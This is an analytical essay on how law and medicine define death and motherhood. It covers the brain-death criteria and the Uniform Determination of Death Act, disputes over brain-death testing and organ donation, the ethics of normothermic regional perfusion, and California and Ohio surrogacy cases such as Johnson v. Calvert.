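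In *Do the "brain dead" merely appear to be alive?* (2017), Michael Nair-Collins and Franklin Miller rejected the claim, often made by defenders of brain death, that a ventilator only makes a brain-dead patient look alive. The machine pushes air in and out of the lungs, but the body itself takes up, circulates and uses the oxygen. A patient with a high spinal injury needs the same machine for the same reason, and we don't say that it only makes him look alive. Defenders can correctly reply that the spinal patient has a working brain, but treating that difference as decisive assumes what they have to prove, that a body without a working brain is dead.

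In 2008 another advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, largely conceded the point about coordination. Most of its members still wanted to keep the whole-brain criterion, and *Controversies in the Determination of Death* gave a new reason for it. They argued that an organism stays alive by doing a certain kind of work, which involves being open to its surroundings, acting on them to get what it needs, and having an inner drive to do so. Breathing is the simplest example, since the body senses a need for air and acts to take it in. On this view, a patient who is conscious or breathes unaided is still doing this work, and one who has permanently lost both abilities is dead.

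Shewmon's evidence does not refute this rationale, which does not depend on how long a body can last or how well its organs cooperate. But the rationale is hard to apply to foetuses, which are alive for months before they can breathe air or feel anything. If taking in oxygen and food through the placenta counts as a foetus's vital work, it is hard to see why absorbing oxygen and food should not count for a ventilated body. The rationale also does not fit the Act. A comatose patient who will never breathe again, but whose pupils still narrow in bright light, does none of the work that the Council described, yet is still alive under the Act because one brain function remains.

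### The brainstem and higher-brain criteria

The Council's reasoning fits British practice better. Parliament has never defined death, but Britain's medical royal colleges adopted a brainstem criterion in the 1970s and the courts accepted it. Christopher Pallis, the neurologist who did most to defend the criterion, argued that the brainstem maintains the capacity for consciousness, the drive to breathe and the tone of the blood vessels, and that nearly all signals between the brain and the body pass through it. British doctors therefore don't need to show that the rest of the brain has stopped working. According to Bernat, the British and American criteria give different results only for the few patients whose injury has destroyed the brainstem but spared the cerebral hemispheres.

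The *higher-brain* view requires even less. A person is dead once consciousness and thought have gone for good, even if the body breathes unaided. Its supporters usually think that each of us is essentially a person or a mind, which needs a working upper brain, while most supporters of the other criteria think that each of us is a living organism. The four criteria disagree about these patients:

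| Patient | Circulatory | Whole-brain, as written | Brainstem | Higher-brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator, entire brain stopped for good | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| The same, but one small region still releases a hormone | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, brainstem destroyed, hemispheres spared | alive | alive | dead | dead if consciousness has gone for good |
| Permanent vegetative state, breathing unaided | alive | alive | alive | dead |

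No country has adopted the higher-brain criterion, and the presidential commission rejected it in 1981. Few people would bury someone who is still breathing, and doctors cannot reliably tell who has lost consciousness for good. Researchers have detected hidden awareness in some patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to use the criterion in a hospital, but it does not refute the claim about what we are, since a supporter could accept the criterion and wait for a better test.

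In 1993 Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody questioned whether the law needs a single line between life and death. They thought of dying as a gradual process in which organs fail at different times, with no single moment when the patient goes from fully alive to fully dead. The law could then set one point for stopping treatment, another for taking organs and a third for burial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would struggle with statements like "Grandmother is partly dead", and that a gradual process may still have one best place for a line. The proposal does make the purpose of each line explicit, but somebody would still have to explain why surgeons may take a heart from a person who does not yet count as dead for burial.

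### All functions of the entire brain

The second patient in the table is common in American hospitals. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without it, patients develop diabetes insipidus and pass huge amounts of dilute urine. Neurologists noticed years ago that some brain-dead patients never developed this condition. This is probably because the pituitary gland, which releases the hormone, and the nerve endings beside it often have a separate blood supply from outside the skull, which can continue when swelling cuts off blood to the rest of the brain. Bernat reports recent studies in which up to half of the patients who met the standard test criteria for brain death still had enough hypothalamic function to prevent diabetes insipidus.

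Those tests do not check for it. Doctors establish that the patient is in a coma, has no brainstem reflexes and makes no effort to breathe. A patient can therefore satisfy the "accepted medical standards" in the Act's second sentence without having lost "all functions of the entire brain", as its first sentence requires.

A committee of the American Academy of Neurology replied that the remaining function is inconsequential. It does not affect whether the patient will recover. But on the theory that death is the loss of coordination, controlling the body's water matters more than narrowing a pupil. Yet a working pupil reflex rules out brain death. The Academy's position makes more sense if consciousness and breathing are what matter, but the Act does not use that standard.

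The mismatch came before the Supreme Court of Nevada in 2015, in a case about Aden Hailu, a student whose father did not accept that she was dead. The court questioned whether the Academy's guidelines established the loss of all brain functions. Nevada's legislature responded in 2017 by naming the guidelines in its statute.

In October 2023 the Academy and three other American medical societies issued a new guideline for adults and children. It requires at least one full examination of an adult and two of a child, 12 hours apart. To test for breathing, doctors let carbon dioxide build up in the blood to a level that would make anyone with a working brainstem gasp. The guideline made the medical rule clearer, but it also made the conflict with the statute more obvious by explicitly allowing doctors to declare death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones.

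The Uniform Law Commission had meanwhile been trying to rewrite the statute. It set up a study committee in 2021 and a drafting committee in 2022, and Bernat advised both. The committees agreed that when the law and good medical practice diverge, the law should usually change. Some critics wanted to drop the brain criterion. The drafters refused, but they considered letting families who reject it prohibit doctors from using it. Another possibility was to tighten the tests by using scans to show that no blood was reaching any part of the brain. But there was little evidence on how accurate such scans are, and Bernat expected transplant organisations to object because fewer patients would qualify as donors.

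By the summer of 2023 the drafters had two versions of the brain criterion, one that kept the Act's original wording and one that required permanent coma, permanent loss of unaided breathing and loss of the brainstem reflexes, which are what doctors test. The American Catholic bishops accepted the whole-brain criterion but opposed the new wording because it would allow doctors to declare death while part of the brain still worked. Critics who reject brain death altogether also opposed it, while many neurologists wanted the law to match their tests. In September the committee's chair paused the work because the two sides were not close to agreeing.

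The bishops' objection shows that the dispute was about more than wording. Neurologists thought the tests had always identified the right patients and the statute described them badly, while the bishops thought the statute described death correctly and the tests sometimes missed a sign of life. Both sides could accept the original text as long as nobody looked closely at the hypothalamus. Bernat also expected any revision to be much harder to get through fifty state legislatures than the original had been.

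### Jahi McMath

Jahi McMath was thirteen when surgeons in Oakland, California, operated on her throat in December 2013 to treat sleep apnoea. She bled heavily and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but three days after the operation they declared her brain-dead. Her mother, a Christian who believed her daughter was alive while her heart was beating, went to court to keep the ventilator on. A court-appointed neurologist agreed with the hospital, and the county issued a death certificate. In January 2014 the hospital released McMath to her mother, who took her to New Jersey.

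New Jersey has recognised the whole-brain criterion since 1991, but its statute forbids doctors to use it if they have reason to believe it would violate the patient's religious beliefs. They must then wait until the patient meets the circulatory criterion. The exemption answered concerns among Orthodox Jews in particular, some of whom hold that a person is alive while the heart beats. Insurers may not refuse coverage because a patient holds such beliefs. California and New York generally give the family only some time or reasonable accommodation, and the patient is still legally dead.

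McMath was therefore legally dead when she left California and a living patient when she arrived in New Jersey. In 2018, after more than four years there, her heart stopped and doctors declared her dead a second time. The difference between the states also affected her family's malpractice suit against the hospital, because they could claim the cost of lifelong care only if she was alive.

During those years she grew and began to menstruate, which requires a working hypothalamus. Shewmon watched family videos in which she seemed to move a hand or foot when her mother asked, and concluded that she had become minimally conscious. Other neurologists did not accept videos as a substitute for an examination, and nobody repeated the full set of tests for brain death. Her puberty is good evidence that she had never lost all functions of her entire brain. The evidence that she was conscious is much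 weaker. If she was conscious, either the original diagnosis was wrong or the tests can't reliably show that a loss is irreversible. Both possibilities are more worrying for doctors than the survival of some hormonal function.

The New Jersey exemption lets families apply their own definition of death, but it abandons the uniformity that the Act was meant to achieve. It also covers only religious objections, so someone who rejects the whole-brain criterion on Shewmon's biological grounds has no right to an exemption, although the biological objection is at least as relevant to whether a patient is dead.

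### Two disputes in Texas

Annelise Camp, aged two, went under in a hotel pool on 25 May 2026 and had a cardiac arrest. At Texas Children's Hospital, an EEG showed no definite activity in her brain, and a neurologist found no brainstem reflexes. When doctors recommended formal testing for brain death, her parents sued to stop them. Ma (2026), in *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing*, writes that most such lawsuits begin after doctors have declared a patient brain-dead. The Camps hoped that without a declaration the hospital would have to continue treatment. They told the court that testing conflicted with their religious beliefs. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that supported them, argued that a patient is alive as long as the heart beats.

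On 29 May a judge barred the tests before hearing from the hospital. Texas Children's Hospital's *Defendants' Traditional Motion for Summary Judgment and Request for Oral Hearing* (2026) gives the hospital's account of what followed. The hospital contacted at least 36 other facilities about taking the girl. All but one refused, and that one would not consider her without the results of the tests her parents were trying to prevent. On 11 June the judge gave the parents two more weeks to find a hospital, after which the doctors could test. A hospital in Louisiana took her on 24 June, the day before testing could have begun.

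The girl died on 3 August, shortly after her breathing tube was removed. Ma (2026), in *Houston area girl at center of brain death testing debate has died*, could not establish why it was removed. Eleven days after her death, Texas Children's Hospital asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. Texas law does not require hospitals to get consent for brain-death testing. A law professor told Ma in June that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on whether the tests are legal.

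The bioethicist David Magnus, interviewed in *A family blocked brain death testing. What happens next?* (Pratt, 2026), thinks that families who want medical care must let doctors obtain critical information. Ryan Martin, a doctor in the same article, warned that delays take up intensive care space that other patients need. But brain death testing differs from most other tests because its result can end the hospital's duty to treat. The test for breathing also carries a small risk for a patient who turns out to be alive. These are reasons to tell families what is coming and give them time. A permanent right to refuse would go much further, because it would let any family, for any reason, keep the whole-brain criterion from applying.

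In the other dispute, doctors had already completed the tests. They declared Emanise Timothee, aged 38, brain-dead at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas on 17 November 2026. The Dallas Focal's *Transplant Agency Sues Baylor Scott & White* (2026) reports that she had registered as an organ donor in Buffalo, New York, in 2016. Her family opposed donation, and the hospital refused to go ahead without a court order. Gift of Life Alliance, the agency responsible for recovering the organs, sued the hospital two days after her death. It argued that under Texas law only the donor can revoke a donation, so the family's objection had no legal effect.

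The next day a Dallas County judge ordered the hospital to keep Timothee on the ventilator and help the agency recover her organs, with a further hearing to follow in December, according to a CBS News report quoted in *Judge Orders Brain-Dead Woman Kept Alive to Take Her Organs* (Smith, 2026). In a similar Minnesota case, the agency involved dropped its suit within a day because the family and the hospital had stopped opposing the donation, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit against HCMC for violating rights of organ donor is dismissed*.

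Smith, a longstanding critic of transplant policy, accepts that the agency may be legally right but thinks overriding families will make people less willing to register. He does not know why Timothee's family objected, but suggests they may have doubted that she was dead. According to the headline on his column, the judge ordered a brain-dead woman "kept alive", although the agency had a claim to her organs only because she was legally dead.

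## Is a donor still dead once blood flow has been restarted?

The disputes in Nevada, California and Texas were about the brain. The circulatory criterion seemed safer. Once a heart had stopped for good, the brain soon died too, so the patient was dead by every criterion, provided nobody restarted the blood flow after declaring death. Some transplant teams now restart it inside the donor's body to keep the organs healthy, a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion (NRP). This has split the older concept of death as well, because "circulation has ended for good" can mean that it cannot return, that it will not return, or that it will never again reach the brain.

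### Donation after circulatory death

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the American organ system, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. In a board briefing, OPTN (2026) counted 943 donors in 2010 whose organs surgeons had recovered after circulatory death, 12% of all deceased donors. By 2024 there were 7,283, or 43%. The usual sequence is as follows:

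1. Doctors and the family decide to withdraw life support because they see no hope of a meaningful recovery. The patient typically has a severe brain injury but still has some brain function, and so is alive by both criteria. A few donors are conscious and decide for themselves, such as people with advanced motor neurone disease who depend on a ventilator.
2. The treating team withdraws the ventilator and other support. If the heart keeps beating for too long, the organs deteriorate and the team abandons the donation.
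3. When circulation stops, nobody attempts resuscitation. Doctors wait to make sure that the heart does not restart by itself.
4. A doctor who is not on the transplant team declares death, and the surgeons begin.

The sequence is meant to satisfy the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead and must not cause death by taking them.

OPTN's policy required a waiting period but didn't fix its length until 2026, when OPTN announced that its board had set a minimum of five minutes. There is good evidence for that figure. Dhanani and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 on the heart and blood pressure tracings of 480 patients after doctors had withdrawn life support. The heart became active again in 67 of them, after a pause of at most 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Five minutes is therefore long enough to be fairly sure that a heart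 won't restart unaided, but not to be sure that a resuscitation team couldn't restart it.

### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

A loss of circulation is *irreversible*, in the strict sense, if nothing anyone could do would restore it. It is *permanent* if it won't restart by itself and nobody will restart it. Suppose two men's hearts stopped five minutes ago, and both men are in the same physical condition. One has refused resuscitation, and a doctor declares him dead. A team revives the other, and nobody thinks he has come back from the dead. Both losses may have been reversible, but only the first man's was permanent.

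Critics find it strange that whether a person is dead should depend on what other people intend. Defenders reply that doctors have always declared death this way. A doctor who finds an elderly patient without a pulse does not wait until resuscitation is impossible. Since a permanent loss soon becomes irreversible, they argue, declaring death a little early makes no difference to the patient. But the 1981 Act requires "irreversible" cessation. Italian law comes closer to the strict sense of that word by requiring twenty minutes without electrical activity in the heart.

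Heart transplants had already challenged the permanence reading. In 2008 surgeons in Denver reported transplanting hearts from three infants after circulatory death. Robert Veatch, Beecher's former student, objected that a heart that beats in someone else had not stopped irreversibly. One could answer that the Act refers to circulation, not to the heart, and that the donor's own circulation never resumed. That answer doesn't work for NRP, which restarts blood flow in the donor's body.

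### What the pump does

Surgeons can limit the damage to organs after the heart stops by cooling them and removing them quickly, or by keeping them working on a machine outside the body. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), they connect the donor's large blood vessels to a machine that warms the blood, adds oxygen and pumps it back into the body.

NRP has two forms. In abdominal NRP, the team blocks the aorta, the main artery from the heart, near the diaphragm, so that blood reaches the liver and kidneys but not the heart or lungs. In thoraco-abdominal NRP, blood also reaches the chest, and the heart usually starts beating again. The team can then take the donor off the pump to see how well the heart performs. In a 2023 comment on a draft of OPTN's *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, Kari Esbensen pointed out that at this stage the donor's own heart is maintaining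 the circulation.

The brain has been without blood for only a few minutes, and nobody has tested whether it has stopped working for good. Fresh blood might restore some of its functions, so in the thoraco-abdominal form the team closes the three arteries that carry blood from the top of the aorta to the head and arms. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) recommends closing each artery separately, because a single clamp across several may slip or fail to seal them all. Surgeons should then cut each artery beyond the closure and leave the end open, so that any blood that gets through drains away instead of reaching the brain.

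### The case against NRP and the replies

The American College of Physicians called for a pause in NRP in 2021, arguing that restarting circulation undoes the condition on which doctors declared death, and that closing off the brain's blood supply then amounts to inducing brain death. A year later two lawyers, Alexandra Glazier, who ran New England's organ agency, and Alexander Capron, who had helped to develop the Act, argued that NRP does not fit American legal standards for determining death. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross made the same point to NPR in November 2026, saying that circulatory death means "we're not going to attempt to reestablish circulation".

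Ross's objection applies even on the permanence reading. If permanence depends on what people are going to do, then a plan to restart the circulation makes the declaration of death false when the doctor makes it. The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations assures readers in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that NRP begins "only after a patient has died", but on Ross's argument, whether the patient has died depends partly on what the surgeons do next.

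Defenders can reply that the pump serves the organs and doesn't restore the patient's circulation, much as a machine might keep a heart beating in a box. But hospitals use the same kind of pump to keep living patients alive, and the surgeons' purpose doesn't change what the blood does in the body. The donor differs from those patients because no blood reaches the brain, so the reply works only if circulation to the brain is what matters in determining death.

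Bernat and colleagues defended this brain-based view of NRP in the journal *Transplantation* in 2023. They hold that a stopped circulation counts as death because it deprives the brain of blood, so blood flow elsewhere is irrelevant. The three readings give different results once a team plans to use NRP:

| "Circulation has ended for good" means | Donation without NRP | Abdominal NRP | Thoraco-abdominal NRP |
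|---|---|---|---|
| No available treatment could restore it | may still be alive at five minutes | may still be alive at five minutes | may still be alive at five minutes |
| It will not return to the body | dead | disputed, as blood returns to part of the body | not dead |
| It will not return to the brain | dead | dead, if no blood reaches the brain | dead, if no blood reaches the brain |

All three kinds of donor are clearly dead only under the brain-based reading. That reading also resembles the single criterion Bernat proposed in 1981. But the states did not enact that proposal, and the Act's circulatory clause does not mention blood flow to the brain.

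New England's agency found the brain-based approach promising but was not ready to rely on it for thoraco-abdominal NRP. In its comment on the 2023 draft, it said it was introducing abdominal NRP, in which the heart doesn't restart, but would not use the thoraco-abdominal form until the legal and ethical doubts were resolved. It preferred to restart hearts outside the body. It also warned that good results for recipients could not settle whether the donor was dead.

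Esbensen's main objection was that surgeons would have no need to close the arteries if the brain had already stopped for good. If it had not, closing them ensures that it does, which looks like a breach of the second part of the dead donor rule. Whether closing the arteries causes death depends on what the procedure is compared with. If the patient had been left alone after the heart stopped, the brain would have received no blood either, so the surgeons have not deprived it of any. But compared with running the pump and leaving the arteries open, closing them stops the brain from recovering. The first comparison seems fairer because the decision to withdraw treatment had already ruled out using a pump to revive the patient, but it supports the surgeons only if no blood reaches the brain.

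OPTN's Ethics Committee acknowledged these doubts in its draft, and said that NRP increased the number of usable organs without worsening recipients' outcomes. It advised proceeding cautiously, which OPTN's own Patient Affairs Committee called ambiguous. Another commenter, D. Joy Riley, thought that benefit to recipients had "mattered rather too much" to the Ethics Committee. The evidence that no blood reached the brain was also thin. One participant in a regional meeting objected that it came from blood flow studies of two people. *The American Society of Transplant Surgeons Consensus Statement on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, by Wall, Adams and colleagues, reports that the society met in San Diego in June 2023 to agree on ethical principles and standards for both forms.

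### Blood reaches the brain

Some transplant teams then saw signs that blood was reaching the donor's brain. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon on the Patient Affairs Committee, was the first to report such cases to HRSA, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). "We have seen signs of life in NRP when the brain has been reperfused," she told NPR. At HRSA's direction, OPTN set up a workgroup in October 2025, and on 21 November it issued a safety notice. OPTN had verified reports of blood returning to the brain, which it called extremely rare and blamed on failed clamps, unusual anatomy and unnoticed side routes for the blood. There was still no national standard for NRP, so OPTN could only recommend that teams close, cut and drain the vessels.

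John Magee, the president of OPTN's board, sent out refined recommendations on 13 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* advises that teams must not give donors paralysing drugs. A paralysed donor could not try to breathe, which would hide a possible sign that blood has reached the brainstem. If signs of life appear, the team must immediately return the donor to the doctors who were treating them before.

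These recommendations come close to implicitly adopting the brain-based reading. In thoraco-abdominal NRP, a heartbeat is intended and does not stop the procedure, but an effort to breathe does. For most of history, either would have been a reason to doubt that someone was dead. Returning a donor to the treating team also implies that doctors may have to withdraw the declaration of death. The donor's prospects would be poor, because surgeons may already have cut the arteries to the head.

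Movements are also hard to interpret. OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) records a debate at the group's 11 June meeting about whether a movement of the diaphragm shows that the brain has received blood or could be a spinal reflex. Members noted that existing research does not fully settle this. They agreed that the organ team should not decide whether the movement was a sign of life, but should stop so that the treating team could reassess the patient. This keeps the people who want the organs out of the decision, as the Harvard committee recommended in 1968, but the treating doctors have no better test than the organ team for telling a reflex from returning brain function.

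### What donors agree to

The workgroup also discussed the difference between authorisation and informed consent. Authorisation is permission to take organs after death, which many donors give years earlier when they register. Informed consent is a patient's or representative's agreement to a medical procedure after hearing about its risks. On 28 May, according to OPTN's minutes, the workgroup agreed that steps before death, such as inserting the pump's tubes, require informed consent.

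In June a member asked whether registering through a driving licence was enough to authorise NRP. Several others worried that people who register may never have considered that blood could return to their brains. Some of this doubt about consent comes from doubt about whether the donor is still dead, because if the donor were certainly dead throughout, registration should be enough, as it is for other ways of recovering organs.

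Some families might refuse NRP because the heart restarts in the body, while others might choose it because it makes donation more likely to succeed, according to Kusterbeck's report on the transplant surgeons' standards. In 2023 the procurement organisations opposed a uniform, detailed disclosure, arguing that families want different amounts of information. But OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* states that families must have the chance to learn, before deciding, why teams use NRP, how likely the organs are to start working again, and how surgeons keep blood from the brain. A family told only that a machine will "preserve the organs" could easily fail to realise that the heart may beat again.

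### The first national policy

On 6 November 2026 OPTN's board approved the first phase of a national NRP policy, to take effect on 6 December. According to NPR, surgeons must cut the vessels to the brain as well as clamp them, and the policy recommends against paralysing drugs. Raymond Lynch, HRSA's director of transplantation, called the cutting a second safeguard in case a clamp fails. He argued that NRP is ethical and safe if teams do it properly, and could ease a shortage in which about 12 Americans die every day waiting for an organ.

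Morgan doubts that the policy adds much protection for donors, since most surgeons already both clamp and cut. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, thinks OPTN should have dealt with the fundamental questions before writing rules for the procedure. The policy may well make it less likely that blood reaches a donor's brain, but only legislatures and courts can decide whether keeping blood out of the brain is enough to make the donor dead under the Act.

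The public had little say in this first phase. In May, Magee had promised that any NRP policy would go out for public comment. People commenting on the general rules for circulatory death asked how death remains permanent if a team uses NRP. In its August briefing, OPTN called the question out of scope and said they could soon comment on an NRP policy. The board then adopted the first phase as an emergency measure, before the public could comment on it.

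## Who is the mother when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth?

American law already had a statute on death when surgeons began restarting donors' circulation. But judges who had to decide which of two women was a child's mother were working with laws written before a woman could give birth to a child conceived from another woman's egg. Roman lawyers had held that the mother is always certain, because people could see who gave birth, and that woman had always supplied the egg too.

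Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978 to the woman whose egg doctors had used. By the mid-1980s, doctors were also transferring embryos to women who had not supplied the egg. In *egg donation*, one woman gives an egg so that another can carry and raise the child. In *gestational surrogacy*, a surrogate carries an embryo made from another woman's egg for people who plan to raise the child. These intended parents may supply the egg and sperm themselves or use donors for either or both.

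The Roman principle does not settle these cases because it has two readings. It may mean that giving birth makes a woman a mother, or that the genetic tie does and birth was only perfect evidence of it. The same question had come up about a stopped heart, which could be death itself or a sign that the brain would soon be dead.

### Johnson v. Calvert

The best-known attempt to settle the question is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993). Crispina Calvert had a hysterectomy in 1984 but could still produce eggs. Anna Johnson, a nurse, heard about her from a co-worker and offered to carry a child for Crispina and her husband, Mark. In a contract signed in January 1990, the Calverts agreed to pay Johnson $10,000 in instalments and buy a $200,000 insurance policy on her life, and Johnson agreed to give up "all parental rights". Four days later, doctors transferred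 an embryo made from Crispina's egg and Mark's sperm to Johnson's uterus.

The Calverts and Johnson soon fell out. Mark Calvert learned that Johnson had not disclosed several stillbirths and miscarriages. Johnson thought the couple had done too little to get the insurance, and she felt abandoned when she went into premature labour in June. In July she wrote that she would keep the child unless they paid the balance. The Calverts sued to be declared the parents, and Johnson sued to be declared the mother. The boy was born on 19 September.

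The lower courts relied on genetics. The trial judge ruled that the Calverts were the "genetic, biological and natural" parents and that Johnson had no parental rights. A year later the appeal court agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate* quotes the court's presiding judge, David Sills, as writing that if a blood test shows a woman is not the natural mother, "the case must be decided accordingly". His court read the statute to mean that a woman could rely on having given birth only if a blood test had already shown that she was the natural mother, so giving birth could not help a woman who had no genetic link to the child.

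California's Supreme Court reached the same result by a different route. The only relevant statute was the state's Uniform Parentage Act of 1975, which legislators had passed to give children of unmarried parents equal rights. The court reasoned as follows:

1. Under the Act, a woman "may" establish that she is the natural mother by proving that she gave birth, or by other means in the Act.
2. Those other means were written for fathers, but the Act told courts to apply them to mothers where practicable. A man could prove fatherhood with a blood test, so a woman could prove motherhood with one.
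3. Johnson had proved that she gave birth and Crispina had proved the genetic tie. The Act did not rank one proof above the other.
4. California law recognised only one natural mother for each child, so the court needed some further ground for choosing.

The majority held that when one woman gives birth and another is the genetic mother, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth and raise the child as her own. It reasoned that the boy would not have existed without the Calverts' plan, and that nobody would have let Johnson carry him if she had said beforehand that she meant to be his mother. The majority also thought that people who deliberately bring about a child's birth are likely to have its interests at heart. Without such a rule, a couple could change their minds and leave a surrogate with a child she had never planned to raise. The majority noted that in an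 ordinary egg donation, the same rule makes the birth mother the natural mother, rather than the donor.

The American Civil Liberties Union had suggested that the boy could have two mothers. The majority rejected this in a footnote because it would diminish Crispina's role. The footnote was important because the court had to choose between the two women only if the boy could have just one legal mother.

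Johnson also argued that surrogacy contracts amount to selling babies and exploit poor women. The majority replied that the Calverts had paid her to carry and deliver the child, not to give up parental rights, and that nobody had shown that surrogacy exploits poor women more than other badly paid work. Justice Armand Arabian agreed that Crispina was the mother but refused to endorse surrogacy contracts, and thought the legislature should consider them first.

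Justice Joyce Kennard, the only dissenter, agreed that the two women had equal claims but not that intention should decide between them. She pointed out that the child would not have existed without Johnson either. The majority had quoted a commentator who wanted to credit whoever first had the idea of the child. Kennard objected that the law treats songs and inventions this way, but children are not property. She also argued that a court should not order someone to hand over a child as it might order delivery of "a truckload of nuts and bolts". Under the majority's rule, the surrogate would always lose to a genetic mother who had planned the birth, even one who had become unstable or addicted to drugs during the pregnancy.

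Kennard preferred a model law from 1988, drafted by the same commission that wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act. It made the birth mother the legal mother unless a judge had approved the surrogacy agreement before conception, after checking that the intended mother medically needed it and that everyone had received counselling. California had not adopted the model law, so Kennard would have sent the case back for a judge to decide which woman would better serve the child's interests, without favouring the wealthier one.

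The majority answered that a best-interests test confuses who a child's parents are with who should have custody. That is a good reply, because a woman who has just given birth to her own genetic child doesn't have to prove that she would be a better parent than someone else. A best-interests hearing also leaves a baby without a settled mother until the hearing ends. But Kennard was right that Crispina's role in causing the child to exist can't favour her over Johnson, because both women were necessary. The better argument for the majority is that all three adults had agreed in advance who would raise the child, and the Calverts had acted on that agreement.

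### When is there a tie to break?

The majority turned to intention because both women had met a recognised test of motherhood and a child could legally have only one mother. Later Californian cases changed these conditions.

In the California Court of Appeal's *In re Marriage of Moschetta* (1994), one woman was both the genetic and the birth mother. Elvira Jordan had agreed to be artificially inseminated with Robert Moschetta's sperm and to let his infertile wife, Cynthia, adopt the child. The marriage broke down, and Robert left home with the baby. He argued that Cynthia was the mother because all three had planned it that way, although Cynthia now supported Jordan. Judge Sills wrote that there was "no 'tie' to break", because Jordan met both tests of motherhood. The contract also could not replace her consent to adoption, which California required a birth parent to give in front of a social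 worker.

Jordan had made much the same promise as Johnson. Under this ruling, a surrogate's promise counted against her only if she had carried another woman's egg. Jordan's case also supports the distinction between parentage and custody. She won the ruling but later lost joint custody of the girl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surrogate Loses Joint Custody of O.C. Girl, 5*.

In *K.M. v. E.G.* (2005), two women met the tests for motherhood, but the Supreme Court of California did not have to choose between them. K.M. gave eggs to her partner, E.G., who gave birth to twin girls in 1995. The couple raised the girls together for five years and then separated. K.M. had signed a clinic's form giving up any claim to the children, and the trial judge believed E.G.'s account that they had agreed she would be the only parent. If the court had decided the case by intention, E.G. would have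 been the only mother.

The court held, four to two, that both women were mothers. K.M. wanted to be a mother alongside E.G., so the court did not have to choose between them. The majority limited the earlier statement that a child has only one natural mother to cases like the Calverts', in which a second mother would have been a third parent. It also held that K.M.'s waiver had no effect, because the couple had planned to raise the children in the home they shared and a parent cannot sign away her duty to support a child.

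Justice Kathryn Werdegar objected in dissent that egg donation and surrogacy agreements are "two sides of the same coin". Both involve a woman who supplies an egg, a woman who carries the pregnancy, and an agreement about who will be the parent. It is hard to see why Johnson's agreement should count against her when K.M.'s did not. The twins had grown up with both women, which could justify the difference, but the majority expressly declined to rely on their best interests.

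The California Court of Appeal had already faced a harder problem in *John A. v. Buzzanca* (1998), because nobody with a biological claim wanted the child. Luanne and John Buzzanca had arranged for a surrogate to carry an embryo made from a donated egg and sperm. John filed for divorce less than a month before the birth in April 1995 and denied any responsibility for the child. The surrogate did not want to be the mother, and the court did not know who the donors were. The trial judge decided that the girl, Jaycee, had no lawful parents.

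The appeal court reversed this in another opinion by Sills, who had relied on blood tests in 1991. California already treated a husband as the father if he agreed to his wife's insemination with a donor's sperm. Sills argued that the same rule applied to a couple who agreed to a surrogate's pregnancy, so Luanne and John were both lawful parents. He wrote that "a deliberate procreator is as responsible as a casual inseminator", so John owed child support even if Luanne had promised to take full responsibility.

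Intention had earlier broken a tie between two biological mothers. Here it made parents of two people who had no biological connection to the child, and it imposed a duty on a man who did not want one. The argument from causation works better for imposing that duty than for breaking the tie. Kennard's point that a surrogate also causes the birth is a good reason not to dismiss the surrogate's claim, but it does not excuse John for abandoning a child whose birth he had arranged.

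### Genetics first or birth first

In Ohio, Judge W. F. Spicer rejected the intention rule in *Belsito v. Clark* (1994), a case in which nobody was fighting over the child. Shelly Belsito had lost her uterus to cancer, and her sister, Carol Clark, was carrying an embryo for her without pay. The hospital told Belsito that the birth certificate would name Clark as the mother and record the boy as illegitimate because Clark was not married to his father. Before the birth, the Belsitos asked the judge to recognise them as the parents.

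Spicer objected that intention can be hard to prove, and that the intention rule gives no answer if both women plan to raise the child. He also disliked letting adults settle parenthood by private agreement, often for money. In adoption, by contrast, a mother must give up her child before a neutral official, without pressure, and the state can check the new parents. He thought the intention rule also gave too little protection to the person whose genes were used, because it could make a surrogate the legal mother of another woman's genetic child without the other woman's consent.

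Spicer therefore ruled that the people who supply the egg and sperm are the natural parents, and also the legal parents unless they have given up their rights. He saw a further advantage in this rule: a surrogate cannot sell a parental right she never had. But this assumes that genetics determines who the mother is, so it is not an independent reason for the rule.

The genetic rule suits the Belsitos, but under it a woman who uses a donated egg can be the legal mother only if the donor waives her rights. Religion News Service (1996) describes an Ohio divorce in which the husband, Donald Ezzone, cited the ruling in a dispute over children conceived with donated eggs. The case against him included two contracts stating that his wife would be the legal and natural mother. The rule also assumes that all of a child's maternal DNA comes from one woman, and mitochondrial donation has since made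 that untrue in some cases.

Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, the woman who carries a child, "and no other woman", is its mother. In a surrogacy, the intended parents can then ask a court for a *parental order*, which transfers legal parenthood to them. At least one of them must be a genetic parent, the child must be living with them, and the surrogate must give her consent six weeks or more after the birth.

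This rule identifies a mother at the moment of birth without a blood test or a contract. It also protects women who use donated eggs and gives a surrogate time to reconsider after she meets the baby. A Texas judge reached a similar result for Cindy Close, who gave birth to twins from another woman's eggs. According to ABC13's *Judge rules in unusual custody battle of surrogate twins*, the twins' father called her a surrogate with no parental rights, while she said the two of them had agreed to raise the children together.

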